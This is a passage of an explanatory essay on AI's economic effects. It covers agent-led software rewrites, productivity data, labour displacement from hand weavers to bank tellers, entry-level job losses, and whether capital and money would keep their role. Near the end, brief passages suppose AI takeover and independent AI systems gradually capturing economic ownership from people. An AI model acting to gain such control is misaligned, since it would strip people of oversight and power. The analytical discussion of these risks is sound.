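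The clearest cases so far are in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun's code to another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of this work with a team's support and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

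Bun's agents converted nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer had to rely on automatic tests. Such tests suit a rewrite unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. By contrast, an insurer that wants to redesign how it settles claims has no finished version to compare the result with. Both companies were also about as well prepared as any company could be, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells AI programming tools. Neither rewrite required customers or regulators to change anything.

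Claims about agents building new software deserve more caution. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had written an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects with public examples to copy, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as evidence of what agents can do alone.

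The rewrites matter for diffusion because old software is a common obstacle to it. Banks and government offices often keep outdated systems because replacing them is expensive and risky. If agents can replace them in weeks, one of the costs that slowed earlier technologies will fall sharply. But in 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI to their work, which suggests that agents could not yet do this alone.

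### What productivity statistics show

According to the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of work hours that AI saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters, or about 0.34 points a year. If workers turned all that time into extra output, AI would be adding about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, or about a sixth of the latest yearly rate of 2.1 percent.

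An effect of that size is easy to miss because ordinary swings in productivity growth between quarters are several times larger than a third of a point. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The statistics are consistent with a real but modest benefit and rule out only a very large one. In a survey backed by the Federal Reserve, about 70 percent of firms used AI and 80 percent reported no effect on productivity so far, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). Executives seem to expect a similarly modest benefit, forecasting an average gain of 1.4 percent over three years, or a little under half a point a year.

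Scientists are much heavier users. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

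Science can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a month and test eight, and with AI it comes up with fifteen and tests nine. Its backlog now grows by six ideas a month instead of two. It may also test better ideas, since it has more to choose from. But the number of tests has risen by only an eighth, while the supply of ideas has risen by half. Scientists have adopted AI quickly, but the benefit still depends on how fast they can run experiments.

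### Building ahead of use

Investors have often built far ahead of demand. In the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line within a few years. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable because they wrongly believed internet traffic was doubling every few months. Now Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, and most of it is for data centres.

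| Investment boom | Approximate share of national output in the peak or latest year | How long the main assets last |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7% | Many decades |
| American telecommunications, 2000 | 1% | Decades for fibre |
| Four American technology companies, 2026 | 2% | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |

The comparison is approximate. The telecommunications figure includes equipment other than fibre. The 2026 figure includes some spending abroad or on things other than AI, and it leaves out every other company. Still, relative to the economy, AI investment is already about twice the size of the telecommunications boom and less than a third the size of the railway boom.

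Both earlier booms ended badly for investors. British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. In 2002, when most of the new American fibre was unused, the telecommunications company WorldCom went bankrupt. But railway journeys more than doubled in the 1850s, and the cheap fibre later carried video streaming and cloud computing.

A crash shows that investors paid too much or too early. Suppose they spend £100 million on a railway because they expect it to earn £10 million a year, but it earns £4 million. If buyers still want a 10 percent return, the railway is now worth only £40 million, and the original investors have lost most of their money. The trains keep running because fares more than cover the cost of operating them. A new owner who pays £40 million earns the 10 percent return that the original investors expected.

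The same could happen to an AI company with a billion satisfied users. Better evidence of failure would be people giving up AI, or refusing to pay even the cost of running it. Likewise, heavy investment reflects what investors expect rather than how deeply people use the technology.

An AI crash could nevertheless slow diffusion more than earlier crashes did. Railway companies that stopped building still had usable track fifty years later, while AI chips become outdated within several years. The trained models, buildings and power connections would survive a crash, but somebody would have to keep buying chips. Prices might also rise after a crash if AI companies have been selling their services below cost.

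### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The share of work hours saved is now a better measure of how fast AI is diffusing than the number of users, which both sides accept is enormous. If that share keeps rising at its recent pace, it will go from 2.2 percent in mid-2026 to about 2.9 percent in mid-2028, whereas doubling every year would bring it to 8.8 percent. Two more years of the same survey should be enough to distinguish between these two paths, even with a good deal of error in people's estimates.

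That survey may miss work that an agent takes over completely, since nobody spends time on it. Firms would also need to report figures that hardly anyone publishes now: how many tasks agents finish unattended and how many of those a person has to redo, in fields such as insurance and accounting as well as software.

If agents remove the need to learn how to use AI, people who start using it in 2027 should use it for about as many tasks as people who started in 2024. Learning is still a limit if the new users take as long to catch up as earlier beginners did.

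Growth in AI use in the occupations slowest to adopt it would be especially informative. Rapid growth among medical secretaries, for example, would suggest that privacy rules and fixed procedures are weaker barriers than Kapoor and Narayanan believe. Productivity data by industry would show whether AI use is raising output. If productivity growth accelerated by 2030 as broadly as it did in American factories in the 1920s, and accelerated most where firms use AI most, that would be hard to reconcile with the gains taking several decades to arrive.

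## Whether AI will displace workers as earlier machines did

New machines have made some workers richer and others poorer, and British hand weavers went through both within about forty years. They prospered when machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, and fell into poverty as power looms took over weaving. Economists cite their case when they discuss AI because it shows that a machine's effect on workers depends on which part of the work it takes over.

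### Spinning and weaving

Making cotton cloth took two main steps. Spinners twisted raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turned the yarn into cloth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces how quickly machines reduced the labour needed for spinning.

| Method | Hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton |
|---|---|
| By hand, early 1700s | More than 50,000 |
| Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
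| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |

Hand spinners lost their work, but yarn became cheap and plentiful, and only hand weavers could turn it into cloth. In the 1780s and 1790s a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. People could learn the trade easily and work at home, so many former spinners took it up. The number of hand weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

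The first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, but by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Hand weavers' average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830.

A machine complements workers if it raises demand for their labour and substitutes for them if it lowers it. Spinning machines substituted for hand spinners but complemented weavers, because weaving had become the bottleneck in making cloth. The power loom later removed that bottleneck. A programmer who earns more today because AI writes the routine code is in much the same position as a weaver in 1790, and could lose the advantage if AI became equally good at deciding what the code should do.

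Rates for weaving began to fall around 1800, when almost all weavers still worked by hand, so power looms cannot explain the whole collapse in pay. In 1820 factories still employed only about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 hand weavers. The newcomers who had crowded into the trade probably caused much of the early fall, and the machines then made a recovery impossible.

Even so, few weavers left the trade. Cotton factories did not grow fast enough to employ many of them before the 1820s, and some weavers disliked factory discipline. There were still at least 200,000 hand weavers in the early 1830s, so anyone who counted only jobs would have missed the disaster.

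### Engels' pause

Workers in other trades also waited a long time to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared the growth of output per worker in Britain with that of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). He named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

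| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen argues that the new technology required a great deal of capital, such as factories and machines, and that capital was scarce at first. Its owners therefore earned high returns, which rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. They saved part of their profits and built more factories and machines. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output. On this account, growth itself ended the pause. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

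The size of the pause depends heavily on whose wage figures one uses. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) lists the main estimates.

| Source of the wage estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with a revised price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also corrects the estimated growth of output per worker over the same years from 46 to 39 percent. Wages therefore nearly kept up with output per worker in Humphries and Weisdorf's series and grew faster than it in Clark's. But Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these series, and Allen finds Clark's unconvincing.

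Crafts accepts that living standards rose slowly but doubts that factory owners gained at workers' expense. If a mill pays a spinner the same weekly wage while the price of cloth halves, the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to cover the wage, but the spinner cannot buy any more bread. Something like this happened in Britain, which exported much of its cotton cloth at falling prices while workers spent most of their pay on food. When Crafts adjusted wages for the price of what Britain produced instead of what workers bought, labour's share of national income rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Allen's estimates show it falling to 44.4 percent.

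There was also little growth to share, as output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that, under earlier conditions, the period's rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

The pause is therefore good evidence that workers can wait longer than a working lifetime for a new technology to improve their lives much. It is weaker evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners across a whole economy, which is often the point of citing it as a warning about AI.

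### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, developed a model that explains how machines can either raise or lower wages. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and start from a simple formula:

total wages = value added × labour's share

An industry's value added is the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys from others. When machines take over tasks, labour's share of value added falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But firms automate to cut costs, which raises value added and, with it, demand for people in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again, which is the reinstatement effect.

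Suppose a small economy has 100 workers, all of whom keep their jobs whatever happens.

| Situation | Value added | Labour's share | Total wages | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £5 million | 60% | £3 million | £30,000 |
| Automation that saves little | £5.5 million | 45% | £2.475 million | £24,750 |
| Automation that saves a lot | £7.5 million | 45% | £3.375 million | £33,750 |
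| Automation that saves little, plus new tasks | £5.75 million | 55% | £3.163 million | £31,625 |

In the second row, output rises by a tenth and the average wage falls by more than a sixth. If machines take over the same tasks but save far more money, workers gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace people without making production much cheaper. When AI replaces a call-centre worker, other workers are better off if it does the job very cheaply and well. But AI that good could probably take over many more tasks too, and labour's share would then fall further.

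American farming shows how new tasks can make up for lost ones. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Over a somewhat longer period, labour's share in industry rose from 47 to 55 percent, and workers moved from farms into factories and later into offices.

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that this balance has weakened since the 1980s.

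| Average yearly effect on American labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in total wages per person, from all causes | 2.5% | 1.33% |

They inferred automation and new tasks from changes in labour's share in each industry. When that share fell by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted the difference as displacement, and they counted an unexplained rise as reinstatement. Weaker trade unions or less competition between firms could also lower labour's share, so the figures may overstate the role of machines. Slower productivity growth accounts for most of the slowdown in any case.

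### Bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite the cash machine. American banks began installing them in the 1970s. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine, compared with $1.07 at a teller's window, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, explains why teller jobs survived the cash machine. The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Cash machines were only partly responsible for the growth in branches, because deregulation also allowed banks to open more.

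The growth ended around 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. In 2025, 9 percent of customers mainly used branches, down from 36 percent in 2007, according to an article by Vanguard's chief economist in Fortune (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number of teller jobs at 339,200 in 2025 and projects that it will fall another 13 percent by 2035. Vice President J. D. Vance nevertheless told an interviewer that there were more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and gave this as a reason not to fear AI.

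Cash machines took over one of the bank teller's tasks, but customers still had to visit a branch for other things until mobile banking removed most of the reasons to go. Oks concludes that technology seldom eliminates workers by taking over tasks within an existing way of doing business, and is much more likely to eliminate them by making that way of doing business unnecessary. An accountant who uses AI to prepare tax returns faster may attract more clients, as banks did when branches became cheaper. If taxpayers' own AI agents could file directly with the tax office, many of those clients would no longer need an accountant.

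### Horses

Bank tellers could look for other work, but there was no other work for horses once tractors replaced them. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people might lose their place in production as horses had.

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled the goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries could do nearly everything that working horses did, and no new industry needed animals to pull or carry. Owners had no commercial reason to keep a horse whose work was worth less than its feed.

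The economist David Ricardo considered the same possibility for people. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a more pessimistic chapter to his main book, and wrote in a letter that nobody would need labour if machinery could do all the work that workers did. Acemoglu and Johnson think the hand weavers' distress probably helped change his mind.

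### Why people might fare better than horses

The most common economic argument against the comparison rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a robot can fill in 60 forms or deliver 20 parcels in an hour, while a person can fill in one form or deliver two parcels. If there are too few robots to do everything, it makes sense to use the robots for forms and hire people to deliver parcels.

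Comparative advantage implies that people would still have useful work to do, but not that they could live on the pay. If a robot delivers 20 parcels an hour and its time costs £300 an hour, each parcel costs £15, and a person who delivers two an hour can earn up to £30. If companies build so many robots that an hour costs only £10, each parcel costs 50p and the person can earn at most £1 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI and robots are scarce. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some work when machines replaced them, but that work was worth less than the cost of their feed.

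People also keep wanting new things. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that steam, electricity and computers led to jobs nobody had imagined, such as telephone operator and software designer. But if AI could do every new job more cheaply as well, these wants would create work for machines. The exceptions would be services that customers want from a person, as they might with a nurse, a priest or a footballer. Horses eventually benefited from a similar preference. Americans now keep several million, mostly for riding and sport, though far fewer than they once kept for work.

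AI is still a long way from doing every task. Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for whether machines are about to make people economically obsolete, most of which were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and an AI that took over all of it would have to cut hair and calm crying toddlers.

Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies that run the robots. Someone with enough shares could live well without a job, but people who own almost nothing would still need one.

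People can also vote, which most hand weavers could not. Fewer than a tenth of British men had the vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. In 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force (the Peterloo Massacre). Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this lack of power helps explain why workers gained so little from the new machines. Voters today could tax the owners of AI and share out the money, or reserve certain jobs for people. But part of workers' political power comes from their ability to strike and from the taxes they pay on their wages, and both would matter less to a government that no longer needed their labour.

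If AI did every task more cheaply than people, comparative advantage and new wants would do little to support most people's wages. Their incomes would depend mainly on what they owned and on government policy.

### Jobs exposed to AI in 2026

Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do many of its tasks or people already use AI for them. The best-known evidence on these occupations comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group.

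Stanford researchers revised their study in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of jobs and grew by 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence the 19 percent in the headline. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs. The estimate a year earlier was 13 percent. Among workers of all ages, there was little or no gap.

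The gap appeared mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Pay changed much less. The reverse happened to the hand weavers, whose numbers held up while their pay collapsed. A likely reason is that merchants could easily reduce the rate they paid weavers for each piece of cloth, while modern employers are reluctant to cut salaries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs, or account for remote work and interest rates. It kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps in the ADP data are larger than those in national surveys.

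*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses one such survey, the government's Current Population Survey, to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. It finds no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment, even when it includes people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

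These findings are compatible. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a restaurant manager is not unemployed, but the payroll records show one fewer worker in an occupation exposed to AI. The survey evidence makes mass unemployment among graduates unlikely so far, but it provides much less information about whether they are getting the jobs they trained for.

Evidence from other countries also points to a fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer employees were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. South Korea had 285,000 fewer workers under 30 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and 94 percent of the loss was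 in highly exposed industries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in those industries. The country has fewer young people each year, which explains part of the overall loss but not why so much of it was in exposed industries.

Some occupations have shrunk much more. IBTimes UK also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American call-centre employment is 39 percent below its earlier trend, though the bank does not attribute the whole fall to AI. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the automation of this kind of work as their example of a so-so technology. If AI now does the work well, firms and customers should save more than the two economists expected, which would create more demand for workers elsewhere.

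The workers most exposed to AI are also unusually well educated. The power loom let a boy outproduce an experienced weaver, and industrial robots mainly replaced factory workers. By contrast, IO+'s *AI’s real labor impact* (2026), describing research by Anthropic, reports that workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure and are more likely to have a higher education. Cooks and mechanics are among the 30 percent of workers whose tasks hardly appear in Anthropic's data on AI use. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14 percent relative to unexposed ones.

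Exposure to AI can benefit experienced professionals. The revised payroll study found that young people lost ground mainly in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers gained in jobs learned through practice. AI seems to replace many beginners and complement the people who would have trained them. These experienced professionals also have more savings and political influence than the hand weavers did.

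This pattern may be hard to sustain, because today's experienced workers learned their trade by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves their salaries immediately, but may have too few experienced lawyers ten years later. Recruiting from other firms will not work if they have stopped training people too.

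## Whether money and property would keep their role if AI did most work

Money is a claim on other people's work, and most people earn it by working themselves. A nurse earns £20 for an hour on a ward and spends it on half an hour of a barber's time. If AI did nearly all work, the nurse could not earn new claims, but anyone who already owned land, shares or savings would still have theirs.

If AI did most work, the role of money and property would depend on whether goods still had prices, who held claims on those goods, and whether anyone honoured those claims. People who predict that money won't matter after AI often treat these as a single question. But prices could survive even if most people had nothing to spend, and a person could have a legal claim to a fortune that nobody with real power would honour.

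### Planning without money

The economist Jean-Pierre Landau, in *Will Artificial Intelligence kill off money?*, suggests that money might have no role in a world governed by an AI with complete information and unlimited processing power. Machines would decide what to produce, keep accounts of what they owed one another and enforce every contract. Because nobody would default, sellers would not need cash even from strangers.

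A planning AI could do without money as a means of exchange, but it would still need a unit of account. If it had enough electricity to run a steelworks or desalinate a city's water, but not both, it would have to weigh one against the other. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was helping a plywood factory divide work among its machines, and found that the best plan implies a value for each scarce input, which economists call a shadow price. The AI would have to work out something like these prices even if nobody paid them.

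A planner would also have to know what people want, and more processing power wouldn't help much when a person hasn't yet decided between new boots and a concert. People with money can make that decision themselves. Landau recalls that some nineteenth-century firms paid their workers in scrip, which only the company's own shops accepted. Even a generous planner would put everyone in the position of those workers if it handed out food and housing directly. Landau therefore thinks money would be more necessary than ever in an automated economy that people still controlled, and that the best sign of an AI takeover would be money becoming irrelevant.

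Complete planning also requires a single planner. If several companies or governments each had their own AI systems and traded, they would need prices for the same reasons people do.

### Computing power as a currency

If AI can do almost any job, whoever controls computing power can turn it into goods, labour or influence. *Compute As Money* discusses whether computing power could therefore replace money, and assesses both the hardware and credits for time on it against the properties that make money convenient.

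| Property | Hardware | Credits for computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | No. Even identical chips perform differently depending on memory and network | No, for the same reasons |
| Divisible | Only down to a workable minimum size | Yes |
| Easy to pass on | Hard to move, though owners could trade the title | Between customers, perhaps, but other providers would probably refuse them |
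| Durable | It wears out and can fail | Mostly, unless they expire |

Computing power would also be an awkward store of value. Suppose the price of computing halves every year. Someone who lends 1,000 hours of computing and is repaid 1,000 hours three years later can buy only an eighth as much of everything else with them. Better AI might offset the loss by getting more out of each hour, but few people would want a mortgage in a unit whose value depended on which effect was stronger.

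Societies have turned to commodity money before when their existing money or banking system was failing them. China returned to silver in the 1910s after the Qing dynasty fell, and Zimbabwe issued a gold-backed currency in 2024 after repeated currency crises. In the 2000s, Kenyans without bank accounts began paying one another in mobile phone minutes. These precedents suggest that computing credits could catch on where institutions break down, but they give little reason to expect the credits to displace a currency that works. Oil has been enormously valuable for a century, but people don't use it for everyday purchases.

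Computing power is a capital good, like a mill or an ox, because it is useful for what AI can do with it, while money is useful because other people accept it. Computing power could still be worth more than money to its owner if governments or companies restricted access to it, since money could then no longer buy it.

### Why capital might matter more than ever

In an influential essay of late 2024, Rudolf Laine argued that capital would matter more than ever once AI could replace labour. By capital he meant both money and things like factories and data centres. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Rich backers struggle to recognise the best people, who often prefer to work on their own projects. An outstanding AI system, by contrast, can be copied for anyone who can afford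 to run it.

Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without it would lose the skills that have let outsiders rise. Laine worries less about poverty than about a society that can no longer change. Even in his best case, which he compares to a richer and more unequal Norway, people would owe their importance to something a relative did before AI took over most work.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that in the past, the accumulation of capital limited its own effect on inequality. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so as the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, returns stay high however much the rich accumulate, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

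Capital is much less evenly spread than income. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

| In the United States | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth of all kinds | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Above 0.9 |

The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so small investors cannot easily buy into them.

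Differences in saving would widen the wealth gap. Suppose two families each own £1 million, which earns 10 percent a year. One saves half of that income and the other saves nine tenths. After 50 years the first family has about £11.5 million and the second about £74 million. Today, accumulation on that scale across the economy would push returns down and wages up, but with full automation the gap would keep growing.

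The argument depends on near-complete automation. Trammell and Patel accept that labour would keep its value if people were still a bottleneck in some important work. But Laine's concern about power could apply somewhat earlier, because a government can stop depending on most of its citizens while a few still have valuable jobs.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Laine and Luke Drago developed that concern in a series of essays called The Intelligence Curse. Most governments live on taxes from workers and businesses, so they recover what they spend on schools, roads and honest courts when these make people more productive. Firms likewise treat staff well when they need them. If AI produced the revenue instead, governments and firms would lose a financial reason to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve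 their citizens less well than countries with more varied economies.

Oil states have a mixed record. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had long been ruled by the same autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced, arguing that those in real danger of a revolt provided public services to keep the peace.

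If that explanation is right, people living under autocrats with advanced AI would fare badly. Surveillance systems could spot a revolt early, and autonomous drones could put it down without soldiers who might change sides. People could then no longer get public services the way Omanis did, even though there would be plenty of money to pay for them.

Norway did much better than either country. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) attributes the country's approach to strong state involvement in production and to taxes that gave the government a large share of the proceeds. According to Stanford's energy programme, PESD, the political history was messy, and the authorities had to restrain the national oil company, Statoil, at several key moments.

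Other countries have found Norway hard to copy because it had democracy, an educated population and offshore skills before it had oil. Norad's *Will good governance cure the resource curse* reports one researcher's joke that a country would have to start with 4.5 million Norwegians. But the United States and other democracies developing AI also had elections and courts before any windfall from AI. Drago and Laine themselves cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere.

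Norway is evidence that a democracy can share an oil windfall, but much weaker evidence that democracy survives once the state no longer needs its citizens' labour. Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, so the government still depends heavily on people who work. No oil state is a full test, because even those most dependent on oil need people to run ministries, provide security and transport the oil.

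AI differs from oil in two further ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Rulers who relied on AI would not have that reason. Oil states also sell to foreigners who earn their money in ordinary economies, and there would be no such customers if AI had replaced labour everywhere. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade among themselves and produce for their owners' projects, such as settling Mars.

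A shift in tax revenue from income taxes to corporate taxes would be an early sign that they are right. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, while income taxes shrank, governments would be losing the financial interest they now have in their workers.

### Landowners, lenders and revolutions

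The English aristocracy lost its dominant position even though it owned land, the old economy's most valuable asset. Landowners had the capital and political power to dominate industry, but most of the growth went to newcomers who built factories and railways. Investing in everything would not have preserved the landowners' position, because many of the best new businesses did not need their money. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses this history to argue that people would gradually lose control of an AI economy even if they owned all of it at the start.

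People could lose control of the economy even if AI systems captured only a small share of its growth. Suppose people own the whole economy, and each time it doubles, independent AI systems capture a tenth of the growth on people's holdings. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times larger, and people are about 600 times richer but own only about 60 percent of it. If this continues, they will soon be minority owners.

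The landowners' wealth lasted much longer than their dominance. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) used probate records, which value what people leave at death, to follow Britain's hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, in absolute terms or relative to others. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. It affected peers from business families as well as landed ones, so old-fashioned attachment to land does not explain it well. The study points instead to post-war politics and taxes. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to an eventual 80 percent.

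These records leave out land and other assets in family settlements, and some of the later decline reflects wealth that families hid in trusts. But Mark Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* found a similar pattern among lesser landowners in three counties, who preserved their wealth by moving it from land into safer investments. They had several decades to do this during industrialisation, while owners of assets that AI made obsolete might have only a few years.

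German lenders lost their wealth without anyone confiscating it. Prices rose thirtyfold between November 1918 and June 1922, before the hyperinflation, so the repayment of a loan that could once have bought thirty cows would now buy one. Using company records, Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* that inflation had wiped out pre-existing debts by 1922 and moved wealth from lenders to the shareholders of firms that owed money. Shares generally did very badly, but those of heavily indebted firms returned about 10 percent a year more than those of firms with little debt, after adjusting for risk.

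During Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s, debtors repaid the full sums they owed in marks that were nearly worthless. Bonds and cash could lose their value in the same way in an AI economy if governments printed money to support people who had lost their jobs. If AI instead made goods cheaper faster than governments created money, a fixed sum would buy more each year and lenders would gain.

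Revolutions and wars have destroyed property claims outright, yet the families who lost property often recovered. The abolition of slavery ended the ownership of people and was one of the largest reductions in wealth inequality in history. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson found in *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* that the sons of white slaveholders had almost entirely made up the loss by 1900. An earlier version attributes the recovery partly to white-collar jobs and marriages into higher-status families. In China, the Communists seized land and tried to eliminate class differences. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that grandchildren of the old elite there earn 16 percent more than other people. Knowledge, values and family networks had survived the loss of property.

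| Episode | What happened to the claim | How owners or their families fared |
|---|---|---|
| English landowners, 1870–1935 | The law protected it | Kept their wealth by moving into other assets |
| British peers after 1939 | Governments taxed it heavily | Lost much of their wealth, though many remained rich |
| German lenders, 1918–1923 | It stayed valid but bought almost nothing | Lost out to indebted firms' shareholders |
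| American slaveholders, 1865 | The state abolished it | Sons recovered through jobs, marriage and connections |
| Chinese elite after 1949 | The state seized it | Grandchildren recovered through education and kinship |

Owners best preserved their wealth where they could exchange their property for something the new economy valued and the state let them keep the proceeds. Families who lost everything recovered largely through skills and connections that led to good jobs. If AI replaced labour, this way of recovering would mostly disappear. A family that lost its capital then might never recover, so the initial distribution of ownership would matter more than it did in any of these cases.

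### Whether a small holding would be enough

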